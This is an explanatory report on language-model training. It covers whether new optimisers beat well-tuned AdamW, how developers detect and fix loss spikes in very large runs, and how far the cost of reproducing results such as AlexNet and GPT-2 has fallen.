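The inventor of an optimiser usually reports how much faster it trains than AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists eight methods claimed to be twice as fast and another, Dion, claimed to be three times as fast. Several of the comparisons used the peak learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, 0.0006. Wen and colleagues showed that changing only this number makes AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters.

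Suppose a training run takes 100 hours using AdamW with a poor learning rate, 50 hours using AdamW with a good one, and 45 hours using a new optimiser. The new optimiser is 2.2 times as fast as the poorly tuned AdamW but only 1.1 times as fast as the well-tuned version, which is the fairer comparison. A developer still using the poor learning rate would save 55 hours by switching optimisers, but could save 50 of those hours by changing the learning rate alone.

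Optimisers can need different settings, so giving two of them the same ones does not make a comparison fair. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) examined a version of Muon that reduces weight decay as training goes on. With shared settings, this version appeared to save a factor of 1.52 in compute over ordinary Muon. When each method was tuned separately, the factor fell to 1.03. These models had only 1.9 million active parameters. The remaining advantage grew somewhat in models up to eight times larger, but Xin trained those only once per setting. The experiment shows how large the error from shared settings can be, but not whether the new version is worth using in a large model.

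Comparing optimisers before a training run ends can also mislead. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimisers cross more than once as the rate fell.

### Tests with equal tuning

Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In the smallest experiments, they varied each hyperparameter in turn until no change helped. They then retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values depended on size, and fitted curves to predict those values for the largest model. They measured each optimiser's speed-up by calculating how many tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same final loss.

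In tests by Wen and colleagues, no optimiser beat tuned AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4. Optimisers that treat weights as matrices, such as Muon and SOAP (which applies Adam after rotating the gradient into its main patterns), beat it by a factor of about 1.3 on models below 520 million parameters but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, with the longest training, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98 per cent on ten benchmarks and the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.15, so Muon's lower loss brought no visible benefit. The researchers extrapolated their curves and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

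Semenov and colleagues reached a different ranking in the same month, September 2025. On models of 720 million parameters, the best two methods were MARS, which reduces noise in the gradient, and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average to AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, because averaging out noise helps most when batches are small. The two studies' batch sizes were closer for the 720-million-parameter models. There, Wen and colleagues point to Semenov and colleagues' lower learning rates, some of which were carried over from smaller models without retuning.

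Three months later, Qiu and colleagues disputed the claim that the advantage shrinks. With μP and properly scaled weight decay, Muon, SOAP and a related method called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion. Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls slowly as compute increases. They estimate that a 2 per cent change in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent change in compute.

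Their explanation is plausible, since Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a full search only for AdamW. But Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again found a gain of about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon at that size. They raised it to between 20 and 30 per cent with a modification called Hyperball, which fixes the length of each weight matrix and of each update. In a network with normalisation layers, the length of a weight matrix hardly affects the output, but a step of a given size turns a short matrix further than a long one. Hyperball controls this turning directly, whereas weight decay does so indirectly by limiting the length. As the networks grew wider or deeper, the best learning rate changed by a factor of 1.4 with Hyperball and 2 to 4 without it.

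In the largest of the later tests, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for each token, on data sets of 1 and 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, which contradicts the prediction that Muon would fall behind. The difference was clearest with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where only AdamW got worse. Large batches let a developer use more chips at once, so part of the benefit is a shorter run rather than less computation. Khona and colleagues made the comparison fairer by choosing learning rates that gave each optimiser updates of the same typical size, though this is weaker than tuning each one separately.

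A lower loss per token does not always make a model cheaper to train. Akhtar and colleagues trained small language models of 18 and 34 million parameters, and Muon did better than AdamW with equal data but worse with equal training time, because its reference implementation spent more than half of that time on the optimiser's calculations. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which good programming cut this overhead to below 10 per cent, so the result applies more to users with standard code than to large laboratories.

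Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found a drawback of Muon that better code would not fix. Once the first stage of training used enough data, models trained with AdamW performed better after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) than those trained with Muon. Larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter.

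### AlgoPerf and training without tuning

All of these tests allow the experimenter to tune the optimiser. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, also measures how optimisers perform when nobody tunes them. Each task has a fixed network, a target for accuracy or loss on new data, and a time limit. The score depends on how long an optimiser takes to reach the target on the same hardware, so slow calculations lower its score. An entry that doesn't reach the target in time scores nothing for that task.

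The first competition had two sets of rules. Distributed Shampoo won under the rules that allowed entrants to supply a range of settings to search. Schedule-Free AdamW won under the rules that allowed no outside tuning. Its purpose is to remove the planned lowering of the learning rate, which requires the developer to know in advance how long training will last. It keeps a fast-moving set of parameters z and the running average x of all its past positions, and it calculates the gradient at a point between them:

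y = (1 − β)x + βz

The gradient at y updates z, and the finished model uses x. The averaging damps the noise that a falling learning rate would otherwise reduce.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results from September 2026 for 13 entries. Each entry had to use the same configuration, apart from batch size, on nine tasks ranging from translation to reconstructing medical scans. An entry that was the fastest on all nine would score 1.

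| Rank | Entry | Score | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, revised | 0.568 | 3 of 9 |
| 2 | AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | 0.519 | 3 of 9 |
| 3 | Schedule-Free AdamW, original | 0.467 | 4 of 9 |
| 4 | AdamW with look-ahead momentum (NAdamW) | 0.451 | 4 of 9 |
| 6 | Muon, faster version | 0.423 | 5 of 9 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix as designed | 0.246 | 6 of 9 |

The second-placed entry, AdEMAMix, was accidentally equivalent to AdamW, the old default, because its slow average was set to phase in over 500,000 steps and every task ended long before that. With the slow average working as intended, AdEMAMix came twelfth. A well-tuned AdamW therefore beat nearly every other entry.

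No entry reached the target for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with batch normalisation. The original Schedule-Free AdamW had failed badly on it because it collected the normalisation statistics at y but tested the model at x. The revised version collects them at x, which made training stable but not good enough to reach the target. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10 per cent easier, five entries reached the one for ResNet-50 within half the time limit, and AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second. The ranking is therefore much less certain than the finding that no entry works on every task.

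Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimisers on all nine tasks. They measured speed as the time limit divided by the time taken to reach the target, and estimated the time taken for some runs that ended before reaching it.

| Optimiser | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |

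Tuning NAdamW separately for each task made it 1.5 times as fast on average. Switching from tuned NAdamW to tuned Muon gave a further 1.3-fold speedup, but Muon was slightly slower than NAdamW when each used a single setting for all tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found a similar pattern. With one setting chosen at random from 23, Muon's average loss over training was 13.7 per cent worse than its best, compared with 7.5 per cent for AdamW. With ten tries, both came within 1 per cent of their best.

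Learning rate and momentum were the settings that mattered most in the AlgoPerf trials. NAdamW's best learning rates for two speech-recognition networks barely overlapped, even though both networks learned from the same recordings. DiLoCo, a method that alternates between two kinds of step, did very badly with only 1 per cent of its combinations of settings, compared with 70 per cent for NAdamW. But DiLoCo's learning rates came from a range spanning a factor of about 3, compared with 500 for NAdamW, so much of DiLoCo's tuning was arguably done before the trial began.

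### What has become routine

Someone reproducing a familiar kind of language model can use AdamW with published settings and lose little. If costs fall threefold a year, cutting them by a factor of 1.1 saves as much as waiting about one month, and a factor of 1.4 saves as much as waiting about four months. Correcting a learning rate that wastes half the compute saves as much as waiting seven to eight months.

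A modest gain is worth more to a large developer. Cutting costs by a factor of 1.1 saves about $3.6 million on a $40 million run and about $360 on a $4,000 run, and a few extra trials could use up the smaller saving. This may be why Muon has spread among companies that train very large models. Moonshot AI used a variant, adapted to prevent loss spikes, for its trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and Microsoft used Muon for its 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2.

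Tuning is less routine for an unfamiliar task because there are no published settings to copy. Without retuning, the best AlgoPerf entries failed on a third of the tasks, even though those were well-known tasks with standard networks. A graduate with one week to work on a new problem should still expect to spend part of that week searching for a learning rate.

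## Have very large training runs become stable?

A training run can go well for weeks before the loss, which should fall slowly, jumps within a few steps. Many of these loss spikes pass by themselves, but some ruin the model unless engineers return to a saved copy, or checkpoint, and train again from there. In 2022, spikes and breakdowns repeatedly interrupted large runs at Meta and Google. Some later runs with more compute went smoothly, according to their developers, but two of the largest open-weight runs of 2026 still had trouble that their developers could not fully explain.

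*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, detects spikes by comparing the loss at each step with the recent past:

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here m is the median loss over a recent window, and MAD is the median distance of the losses from m. The factor 1.4826 puts z in units of standard deviations if the noise follows a bell curve. A spike starts when z exceeds 5.

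The largest of the six models has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. In one spike, its loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and the team discarded about 2,550 steps, or 0.6 per cent of the run. The same share of DeepSeek-V3's $5.3 million run would cost about $30,000. Over the whole run, the team rolled back past the latest checkpoint 40 times. Each rollback lost more than 250 steps, so together they wasted over 2 per cent of the run.

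Spikes also take up engineers' time. A program checked the loss every half hour and restarted training from a checkpoint after a bad spike. At one point, five of the six attempts that got far enough spiked at almost the same step. The run got past that step only after going back another 3,500 steps, and it then presumably trained on the same text without spiking. This is consistent with *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, which attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimiser state.

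### OPT-175B and PaLM

Meta trained OPT-175B to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had described two years earlier. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they largely copied GPT-3's settings, partly to reduce the risk of instability. They also dropped parts of their data set that had seemed to cause instability in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training was still often unstable. When the loss diverged, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also tried plain gradient descent, which soon stopped making progress, and a newer version of their training software, which helped.

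Hardware failures were a separate problem. The run used 992 chips, and over two months these failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate schedule covered 300 billion tokens, which would take about 25 days at the highest speed they report. Failures probably don't account for the whole difference between 25 days and two months, because the chips did not always run at that speed.

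Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from the same year, had about 20 loss spikes, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes. The engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. This wasted little compute and did not require knowing the cause, but somebody had to deal with every spike.

### Attention scores and output logits

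One cause lies in attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on others. For every token, the model calculates a query q and a key k, each a list of d numbers. The score between two tokens, and the weight that one token gives to another, are:

score = q · k / √d

weight = e^(score) / sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but scores of 200 and 100 give weights of almost exactly 1 and 0. Small changes in the scores then have almost no effect on the weights, so the gradient nearly vanishes and training can hardly correct the weights if they are wrong. Scores can grow quickly because the model gets q and k by multiplying its input by two learned matrices, and doubling both matrices quadruples the score.

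Query-key normalisation applies layer normalisation to the query and key vectors before multiplying them. Researchers at Google used it in 2023 for an image model with 22 billion parameters. Each normalised vector has a length of about √d, where d is its dimension, so the attention score cannot exceed √d, or 11.3 if d is 128, unless the network learns a larger scale. In *YuLan-Mini* (2024), the method prevented the scores from exploding but increased training time by 34 per cent.

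Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a cheaper method. The method, QK-clip, leaves attention alone and shrinks the weight matrices after any step in which the largest score exceeds a threshold. The model's web page, from Kimi, gives the rule, with W_q and W_k for the two matrices:

r = min(threshold / largest score, 1)

W_q ← r^α W_q and W_k ← r^(1−α) W_k

If the threshold is 100, the largest score is 400 and α is 0.5, then r is 0.25 and both matrices are halved, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot combined this rule with Muon and called the result MuonClip. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another developer applying the rule separately to each attention head, one of the several attention calculations in a layer. In the small models in *Musec* (2026), MuonClip was the slowest version of Muon, but by less than 6 per cent.

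The model's final outputs can also drift. They are raw scores, or logits, which a similar formula turns into a probability for each possible next token:

p_i = e^(y_i) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(y_j) over all tokens j

Subtracting 100 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the drift. But computers store large numbers less precisely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 64 and 128 are half a unit apart, so smaller differences between logits can disappear. The PaLM team's remedy, z-loss, adds a small penalty to the loss:

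penalty = 0.0001 × (ln Z)²

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, ln Z is 2.4 and the penalty is 0.0006. If all three logits fall by 100, the penalty rises to 0.95, so training pushes them strongly back up.

### Steps that are too large

Other spikes come from the optimiser. Adam's running average of squared gradients lags when gradients suddenly grow, so its steps become too large. Suppose a gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, then jumps to 1 and stays there. With the common defaults of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the next step is 3.3 times the learning rate, and the steps grow to 6.6 times after about a dozen more. If β₂ is 0.95, the average catches up sooner and the steps never exceed 1.1 times the learning rate. But lowering β₂ does not prevent every spike. OPT-175B and all six *K2-Horizon* models used 0.95.

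The learning rate can also be too high for the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is 100 and η is 0.03, the factor is −2, so each step lands on the opposite side of the valley, twice as far from the bottom. Networks tend to move into more sharply curved regions as they train, until the steps are too large and the loss spikes. The parameters often then bounce into a flatter region, which would explain why many spikes end without intervention. Because steps that are too large can cause spikes, developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which is called warm-up.

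Gradient clipping is a more general safeguard. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a limit, the program shrinks it to that limit, which limits the damage one strange batch can do. Zhang and colleagues cut their limit from 1.0 to 0.3 early in the OPT-175B run and found that this helped. But *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that PaLM's loss spiked despite clipping. Watching the gradient gave little warning in the largest *K2-Horizon* run. The gradient's length rose noticeably only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun.

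### Reproducing the failures in small models

Investigating these problems used to require a very large run. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that raising the learning rate in small models can produce two of them, growing attention scores and drifting logits. The remedies used in large models also worked in small ones. With query-key normalisation, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3, which is 2,500 times the peak rate used for OPT-175B.

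Their standard run had 100,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens. For a model with 10 million parameters, that takes about 8 × 10^17 operations, or 1/400,000 of the compute needed to train OPT-175B on 300 billion tokens. Both remedies had already come from large runs, but a researcher with a few chips could now compare them and look for the next problem.

Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. Every run in which an attention score exceeded 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the largest scores in smaller models and used it to predict that the largest score in a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model without query-key normalisation, and it diverged.

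Gradients also shrink as models grow, and in the largest models they were approaching 10^-8, the usual value of the constant ε in Adam's formula. When the gradient equals ε, the step is only half as large as it should be, a problem that developers had largely overlooked. Lowering ε to 10^-15 improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports an ε of 10^-20 for the parts of the model that use AdamW.

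These experiments covered slow divergence, not the sudden spikes that interrupted PaLM's training. They made part of the problem cheap to study, but developers still can't be sure a recipe that works for a small model will work for a large one.

### The record since 2024

DeepSeek reported no rollbacks and no irrecoverable loss spikes in training DeepSeek-V3. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) calls that training "remarkably stable". *Kimi K2* claims "zero loss spike" over 15.5 trillion tokens. Both runs used about ten times the compute of OPT-175B.

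These claims come from companies describing successful products. A company that abandons a run has little reason to publish its records. The word "spike" also has no agreed meaning. *K2-Horizon* counts 226 spikes for its 3.7-billion-parameter model, but that run needed only one rollback. Another developer might have called it spike-free. Rollbacks are easier to compare, and *K2-Horizon* lists them for all six models.

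| Parameters | Steps | Peak learning rate | Spikes | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 0.0008 | 67 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 0.0004 | 226 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 0.0003 | 509 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 0.00015 | 105 | 13 |
| 36 billion (4 billion active) | 1,100,000 | 0.0004 | 33 | 5 |
| 375 billion (23 billion active) | 450,000 | 0.00014 | 376 | 40 |

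The largest model needed by far the most rollbacks per step, even though it had the lowest learning rate. Size does not explain everything, because the 7-billion-parameter model needed three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion-parameter model, although both saw the same batches in the same order. Kimi K2 used about 1.4 times the compute of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, apparently without similar instability. *K2-Horizon* suggests that spikes may have continued late into training because five of the six runs kept the learning rate at its peak throughout.

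DeepSeek's next model is the clearest evidence that a company can have a smooth run and then a difficult one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and took about three times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "notable instability challenges". Rollbacks did not solve the problem, because the spikes came back.

The developers traced these spikes to the model's mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the router picks 6 of 384. The spikes always accompanied extreme values in these layers, and routing seemed to make them worse. DeepSeek found two remedies:

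- After a spike, the program goes back a short way and for a while lets a slightly older copy of the parameters choose the experts. This breaks the loop in which the router and the rest of the network react to each other's latest changes. It adds about 20 per cent to training time while it is on.
- The SwiGLU activation function multiplies two numbers, so two values of 100 give 10,000. DeepSeek limited one number to between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, which keeps the product within 100 of zero.

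DeepSeek does not claim to know why these remedies work. It also replaced ordinary residual connections with a richer version that mixes several parallel signals between layers. This change brought back the old problem of keeping signals the right size in deep networks, and the original form of the design often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. DeepSeek fixed this by restricting the mixing matrix to non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1, so that mixing cannot amplify the signal.

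Problems can also go unnoticed, so a run without dramatic spikes can still waste much of its compute. *No Second Run* (2026) describes two pilot runs that a new team stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens before training its final model. In the second pilot, the router overloaded some experts in two layers, but the average over all layers looked normal. After 1 trillion tokens, the final model averaged 56.8 on 22 benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for the first pilot. The team had also changed its data, so better stability explains only part of the gain.

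### Reinforcement learning, low precision and hardware

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, can fail differently. In the method DeepSeek uses, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If the model gives the same answer every time, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Training can cause this loss of variety, known as entropy collapse, by strengthening a few answers at the expense of all others. It happened to the smallest *K2-Horizon* model during training on mathematics, and the team avoided it by alternating between mathematics and coding.

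The choice of optimiser also affects stability in reinforcement learning. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that high learning rates were unreliable with AdamW and stable with Muon, although tuning AdamW narrowed the gap. Developers seem to have published much less about failures at this stage than about those in pre-training. But a collapse at this stage may waste days rather than months, since reinforcement learning took only 4.7 days for the largest *K2-Horizon* model.

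Low-precision arithmetic saves money but makes training more vulnerable to numerical errors. OPT-175B used a 16-bit format that rounds gradients below a few hundred-millionths to zero. To preserve small gradients, the program multiplied the loss by a large factor, which it lowered whenever numbers overflowed. When the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash to zero. Bfloat16 covers a much wider range, which largely removes the problem. DeepSeek-V3's training did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes ablations to check that this did no harm. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts' weights in 4 bits.

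Hardware still fails, but recovery takes less work. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that engineers resubmitted the job by hand after each failure. They were using a new cluster, and hardware caused most of the interruptions. The *K2-Horizon* team expected faults and had software restart the run automatically.

### Who can now expect a stable run

OPT-175B will be five years old in 2027, and most of what made it difficult to train is already easier. The 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model used about 13 times as much compute as OPT-175B, and its training had 13 rollbacks in 1.1 million steps. The final model in *No Second Run*, which has 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active, used about two-thirds as much compute as OPT-175B. A newly formed team trained it in three months, including the pilots. So it took about four years for organised teams outside the leading companies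 to train reliably with that much compute. Both teams needed large clusters, and neither matches Yudkowsky's example of a single graduate with one week.

Smaller runs became manageable sooner. *LLM-jp* (2024) reports that a Japanese collaboration trained a 13-billion-parameter model in 26 days without any divergence it could not resolve, though it still expected to rely on trial and error. Fine-tuning an existing model is easier still. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports fine-tuning the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model on 128 Huawei chips for 800 steps without a numerical failure. That was a short test, and DeepSeek had already done the difficult work of pretraining the model.

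The individual fixes spread faster than the ability to run a large cluster. Query-key normalisation and z-loss each take a few lines of code, and anyone could copy them once the papers appeared. Another developer was using QK-clip within about a year of Kimi K2. A team that trains a published design at a familiar size can therefore expect few surprises. A leading company benefits less because it keeps changing the design, size and number format, so its next run may fail in a way nobody has described.

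## How much cheaper is it to repeat a famous result?

A team that follows a published design avoids most of the surprises of training and should also spend less. A handful of famous results have recorded costs for both the first training run and a later run that matched it. In most of these cases the cost fell by a factor of 35 to 1,100, over periods ranging from under a year to seven years.

All the figures in the table are for final training runs. Only the figures in dollars include changes in the price of hardware.

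| Result | First run | Later run | Total factor | Factor per year | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012: 90 passes, 0.77 billion operations per image | 2019: 4 passes, 0.39 billion operations per image | 44 | 1.7 | Network design, normalisation, residual connections |
| Image recognition at ResNet-50's level (DAWNBench) | 2017: $2,323 | Under a year later: $12.60 | 184 | 184 in under a year | Code, chips, rental prices, training method |
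| English–French translation | 2014: 4.0 × 10^19 operations | 2017: 6.6 × 10^17 operations | 61 | 3.9 | The Transformer |
| Go at ELF OpenGo's level | 2018: thousands of GPUs, two weeks | 2019: fewer than 30 GPUs, 19 days | 50 | 50 in about a year | Richer training signals, knowledge of Go |
| Protein shapes (AlphaFold 2, main stage) | 2021: 128 TPU cores, 7 days | 2024: up to 2,080 GPUs, 10 hours | 17 in time, no clear fall in cost | – | More and faster chips, better code |
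| GPT-2 | 2019: $43,000 | January 2026: $73 | 590 | 2.5 | Chips, training method, code, data |
| GPT-2, later record | 2019: $43,000 | March 2026: $40 | 1,090 | 2.7 | The same, with a newer data set and AI agents |
| Smallest GPT-2, on fixed hardware | May 2024: 45 minutes | June 2026: 77 seconds | 35 | 5.5 | Training method and code only |

### Image recognition

AlexNet is the image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues described in 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a copy of it at OpenAI. The copy had the right label among its first five guesses for 79.1 per cent of test images. They then worked out how much computation 15 later networks needed to do equally well. The best of them, EfficientNet, needed 4 passes over the training images where AlexNet had made 90, and about half as many operations per image:

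(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) = 44

Some newer networks needed more computation than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. VGG-11 needed about 1.4 times as much, although it is more accurate than AlexNet once fully trained.

The factor of 44 depends on how it was measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. The learning rate also matters. At first, many of the later networks reached the target at exactly the same point, just after a scheduled tenfold cut in the learning rate. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four. Further tuning might have raised the factor above 44, because nobody had designed the later networks to reach such a modest target quickly.

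EfficientNet also came out of an automated search through many possible designs, and the factor of 44 leaves out the cost of that search.

Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and each operation also became cheaper. If hardware improved by a factor of 11 over the same seven years, as the original version of Moore's law implies, the cost in money fell by a factor of about 480, or a factor of 2.4 a year.

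DAWNBench, a contest run from Stanford University, measured cost in dollars. Entrants had to train an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy of about 93 per cent, again counting the first five guesses. Hernandez and Brown report that the price fell from the organisers' $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. They date the cheaper run to September 2017, but the contest only opened late that year, so 2018 seems more likely.

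Better methods can explain only a small part of that fall. By Hernandez and Brown's count, the operations needed to reach ResNet-50's level fell only tenfold in four years. The rest must have come from cheaper rental, newer chips and code that used the chips more fully. The organisers' first price was probably also well above what a careful user would have paid, and contestants find that kind of waste quickly. The 184-fold fall in the first year is therefore a poor guide to the second.

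### Translation, games and proteins

The computation needed to match an earlier result fell faster in translation than in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the Transformer matched a 2014 translation system after a fifth of its training run, using 61 times less computation than the older system.

In Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched the company's earlier AlphaGo Zero roughly a year later, with about one-eighth of the computation. Facebook built its own version of AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo, using thousands of GPUs for two weeks. In 2019 David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, reported that his program KataGo had surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. He estimated that KataGo had used one-fiftieth of the computation.

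KataGo learned more from each game than AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's network learns to predict the search program's choice of moves and who will win. KataGo's network also learns to predict which player will own each of the board's 361 points at the end, so its training includes feedback on which parts of a position went well. Wu also supplied some facts about Go that AlphaZero had to learn, so part of his saving would not carry over to other problems.

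Repeating OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, took less computation for a different reason. OpenAI had trained the original for ten months, during which the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks and the team repeatedly altered the network. Two months after the program's big match, OpenAI trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game and reached the same skill with a fifth of the computation. Much of the original computation apparently went into working out what to train and keeping up with changes to the game.

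A faster training run isn't always cheaper, as AlphaFold 2 shows. DeepMind's main training stage took about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, or about 21,500 core-hours. In 2024, NVIDIA's *ScaleFold* reported completing the same stage in 10 hours on up to 2,080 H100 GPUs. That is at most 20,800 GPU-hours, but an H100 is much more powerful than a TPU core of that generation. NVIDIA's run was therefore about 17 times faster but probably used at least as much hardware capacity as DeepMind's.

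### GPT-2 in detail

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has since written several small training programs, and one of them, nanochat, now keeps a public list of the fastest runs to GPT-2's level. Willison (2026) quotes his estimate of the cost in 2019:

32 TPU v3 chips × 168 hours × $8 per hour = $43,000

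On 29 January 2026 nanochat reached that level in 3.04 hours on a rented machine with eight H100 GPUs, at about $24 an hour:

3.04 hours × $24 = $73

The ratio is about 590, which Karpathy rounds to 600. Over seven years, that is a factor of 2.5 per year. The $43,000 is estimated from rental prices, but even if it is wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the yearly factor stays between 2.0 and 3.0.

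"GPT-2's level" here means a score of 0.2565 on CORE, an average of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The nanochat model has a different design and was trained on different text, so it could match GPT-2 on those tests and still be worse at something else, such as imitating the style of a web page.

The cost fell unevenly. In July 2024 Karpathy reproduced the full-size GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672 with an earlier program, llm.c, which implies that the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.2 a year since 2019. In October 2025 a 12-hour run of his new program, nanochat, cost about $290 and did slightly better than GPT-2 (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). The price fell to $73 in January 2026, and the project page of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) lists a run of 2.02 hours, or $48, on 4 March. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, gives the list's lowest time as 1.65 hours on 14 March,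 or about $40. The price therefore fell by a factor of 7 from October to March without a new generation of chips. Much of that saving was presumably available earlier to anyone who had looked for it.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the factor of 600 might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
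| Code optimised for the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The four factors multiply to 600, as Byrnes intended, but the split between them is a guess. Byrnes works on AI safety, and he says that he is not an expert on training language models and did not check the split in detail. Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend, a 30 per cent yearly rise in operations per dollar, which compounds to a factor of about 6 over seven years.

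Some evidence supports the large share he gives to data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat's January model learned from pages selected for their educational value. In March, switching to another data set alone cut the training time of Karpathy's project from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a factor of 1.4. Better data may help less with targets other than tests of knowledge and reasoning.

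The split also fits two other estimates, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that both found the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019, or 27 to 41 over seven years. Byrnes's two factors that reduce the number of operations, the learning algorithm and the data, multiply to 40. But the two estimates differ widely on the overall gain. Whitfill estimates that training time on fixed hardware fell by a factor of 707, while Gundlach estimates that cost fell by a factor of about 75. The total evidently depends on how one counts improvements that make a chip run closer to its full speed.

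### A contest on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, also called modded-nanogpt, is a contest to train a language model in the least time on the same hardware, eight H100 GPUs. Contestants start from the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and train until the loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes, which would cost about $18 if the eight GPUs rented for a total of $24 an hour.

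*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record was 3 minutes by January 2025. The lowest time reported by June 2026, in a post by Wang (2026), was 77.34 seconds, for a run that cost about 50 cents. The record time fell by a factor of 15 in the first eight months but by a factor of only 2.3 in the next seventeen, or about 1.8 a year. The average for the whole period, a factor of 5.5 a year, hides this slowdown.

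METR classified the first 77 records by where their main idea came from. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted 3.0 times, and ideas they invented 1.6 times. Most of the early progress came from updating an old program. For example, one contestant cut training time by switching to a newly released library for attention. Original ideas became more common later, and at least one, the Muon optimiser, has since been used to train very large models.

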